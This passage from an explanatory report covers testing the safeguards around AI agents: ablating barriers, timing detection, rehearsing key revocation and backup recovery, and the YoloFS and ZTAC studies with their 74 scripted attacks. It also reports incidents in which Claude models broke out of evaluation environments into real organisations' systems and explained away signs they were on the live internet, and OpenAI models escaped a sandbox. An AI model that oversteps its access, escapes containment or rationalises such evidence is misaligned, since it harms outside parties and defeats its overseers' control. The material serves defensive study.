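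If turning off a barrier makes no difference, the barrier may be useless, or another one may cover the same gap. The tester can find out which by turning off both barriers. To look for a common-cause failure, the tester puts a false entry in a record that several barriers rely on and counts how many of those barriers fail.

**Timing the detection.** The tester picks a time without telling the staff who watch the agent, and has the agent open a decoy file, for example. The clock should run until the agent can no longer act:

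**Time exposed = time to notice + time to decide + time for the cancellation to take effect**

The $30,000 maximum loss for the hypothetical invoice agent depends on a clerk stopping the agent within two days. If the clerk took three days in a rehearsal, the maximum would be $45,000.

**Rehearsing revocation and recovery.** The tester cancels the agent's key while the agent is working, then tries the old key from another machine. Refresh tokens, sub-agents and scheduled jobs need the same check. The person on duty at night should be able to do all this from written instructions.

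To test recovery, the tester restores the newest backup to an empty machine, compares it with the original, and notes how long the work took. PocketOS learned only after the deletion how old its newest usable backup was.

A company can also build recovery into everyday work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the original files until the user accepts them. After each command, YoloFS gives the agent a list of the files that changed. The researchers tried it on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a code formatter deleted documents.

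With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and undid it in eight of the 11 tasks. In the other three it mistook the damage for normal behaviour, but the original files were still safe and the user could reject the changes. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in one. The projects had at most 41 lines of code, and unexpected changes would be harder to spot in a real project. Reading a secret can't be undone, so by default YoloFS requires the user's permission before an agent reads files outside its project.

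**Deciding whether to deploy.** If a barrier fails the test, the company can withdraw the permission it was meant to guard and deploy the agent without it. A named person should have the authority to do this. Carlucci and colleagues could not find such a role in the safety frameworks they read. After any repair, the tester should repeat the whole test and a day's worth of ordinary tasks. The ordinary tasks show whether the barriers get in the way of people's work, which leads people to turn them off. The tester should also run a new test whenever the agent gets a new model, tool or permission.

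### Testing three defences with 74 attacks

In *Names Are Not Objects*, Commey (2026) tests barriers separately and also removes them one at a time. Commey assumes that an attacker already controls the agent completely, and uses 74 scripted attacks that try to read secrets, change protected files, run forbidden programs, send data out or misuse someone's approval. After each attack, a separate check determines whether it achieved its goal, for example by searching a server's records for a planted string.

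The simplest defence is an allowlist, which permits certain commands, files and websites by name. The second defence adds a command sandbox like those in current products. The sandbox prevents the agent's commands from using the network or changing files outside the project, but it doesn't confine the agent itself.

Commey's own system, ZTAC, addresses a weakness that these defences share. They approve a name, but the name may point to a different file or program from the one the rule's writer intended, or may start to do so after approval. ZTAC's *object-bound checks* identify the file, program or website a request would affect, apply the rules to it, and confirm at the moment of use that it is still the same one. A sandbox around the agent forces every request through these checks.

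| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, out of 74 | Attacks held for a person to review |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 0 |
| Allowlist | 66 | 0 |
| Allowlist and command sandbox | 56 | 0 |
| Object-bound checks, without the sandbox around the agent | 12 | 13 |
| Object-bound checks, with that sandbox | 2 | 14 |

In the first row, every attack succeeded with no barriers in place, so the later failures are evidence that the barriers work. In the fourth row, which removes the surrounding sandbox, all ten attacks in which the agent avoided the checks altogether succeeded. Both attacks that beat the full system disguised a secret and sent it to an approved address. Tran-Truong and colleagues proved that permission checks alone cannot stop this kind of leak.

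Ten of the attacks copied the mechanisms of incidents that researchers disclosed in 2025 and 2026. The allowlist alone stopped none of them, and the allowlist with the command sandbox stopped four. ZTAC blocked seven and held three for review.

Commey also tested the separate removal of 14 defences or pairs of defences from ZTAC. Removing the approval step let 18 attacks succeed, more than any other change, so object-bound checks explain only part of the result. The allowlist and the command sandbox had no approval step, so their comparison with ZTAC is less even than it looks. Two of the defences covered the same gap. One type of attack succeeded in all ten trials when both were off, and in none when either was on.

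The 14 attacks held for review are stopped only if the reviewer refuses them. At the error rate that Hossain and colleagues measured with their best display, the reviewer would approve three or four of the 14.

Stronger confinement also prevented some useful work. ZTAC completed 43 of 46 ordinary operations, with eight approval prompts, but only four of seven longer workflows. The results come from a prototype on one type of computer, and Commey designed both the system and the attacks. An attacker who studied ZTAC might find a weakness that these attacks did not expose.

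While building the tests and reviewing the code, Commey found eight flaws in ZTAC that the existing attacks had not revealed. Seven came from confusing a name with an object, the error ZTAC was meant to prevent. In one, a person's approval to read a harmless file could end up covering a secret one. The eighth was a safety setting that broke an ordinary command, which the trials of everyday work had also missed. Commey fixed all eight before the final results and added a test for each.

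### Test agents that could reach the internet

AI companies rely on barriers when they test their own models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access. The test machines were in fact connected to the internet, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the exercises. In six runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, they reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

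Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found those six, about 1 in 23,500. Someone who watched a few hundred runs for bad behaviour would probably have seen nothing wrong. Trying to open an outside web page from a test machine would probably have revealed the connection at once, so the first step tests the agent's access as well as its behaviour.

Detection was also slow. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April 2026, and Anthropic discovered them in late July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed anything. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to raise an alarm.

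The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a similar problem without misconfiguring anything. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately turned on internet access, as it usually did for such tests. In nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer gives test agents internet access by default.

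In all these cases, access determined how far the harm could spread. In a sealed exercise, a model's reckless behaviour can damage only the exercise, but here an open connection let the same behaviour affect outsiders.

The models' own judgement was an unreliable barrier. One model stopped its attack when it realised the target was real, but when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the record, it usually carried on. In a simulation of a faulty exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to model failures, but withdrew that assessment in September after finding that the models had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet.

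An access limit also has to withstand an agent that is good at finding weaknesses. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Fortune, 2026). Checking the settings would not have revealed the flaw the models used. A sandbox that contained last year's model may not contain this year's, so a company should repeat its tests with the most capable model it plans to use. It also needs monitoring and a quick way to stop the agent if the sandbox fails.

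### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one barrier, the configuration of the test environment. Earlier in the year, the company had strengthened its internal security, for example by blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. But that work had not covered evaluations, especially those that other companies ran.

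Anthropic paused its security evaluations while it added new barriers. It moved its riskiest internal security tests to stronger sandboxes and introduced a classifier that looks for escape attempts or unexpected internet access. If it flags an action, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A review of recent internal evaluations found several configuration mistakes that models had exploited, though none had led to a break-in outside the sandbox.

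Anthropic also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to adopt a set of practices:

- The test runs in a sandbox with no internet access by default. Its only outside connection is to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox.
- The testers verify this arrangement before every evaluation.
- Before the evaluation, the model itself looks for weaknesses in the sandbox under close human supervision. It has no internet access while it does so, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first.
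- The testers confirm that the exercise has a solution, because an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look for one outside the exercise.
- The prompt states what the model may and may not do.
- A monitor follows each run, and ends it and alerts a person if the model goes beyond the exercise.

The prompt "You do not have internet access" describes the environment, and when that description was false, it gave the models a reason to treat real systems as simulated. Anthropic now recommends an instruction instead, such as "You should not access the internet", which still makes sense if the connection is open. But an instruction is a weak barrier, since 56 of the 290 reports about damaged or exposed files involved a model that failed to follow one.

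The practices match the first two steps of the test, and the monitor shortens the time to detection. The practices don't include rehearsing revocation or recovery. In a sealed exercise there may be little to restore, but a tester should still check that ending a run also cancels every credential the agent obtained and stops every program it started.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes more cases, which came to light in October. Among other things, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the earlier ones and calls their effects minimal.

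Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can be sure of controlling its agents. Anthropic thus withdrew a permission because it could not yet show that the barriers around that access worked. The suspension makes some tests less realistic, because many agents in everyday use have internet access.
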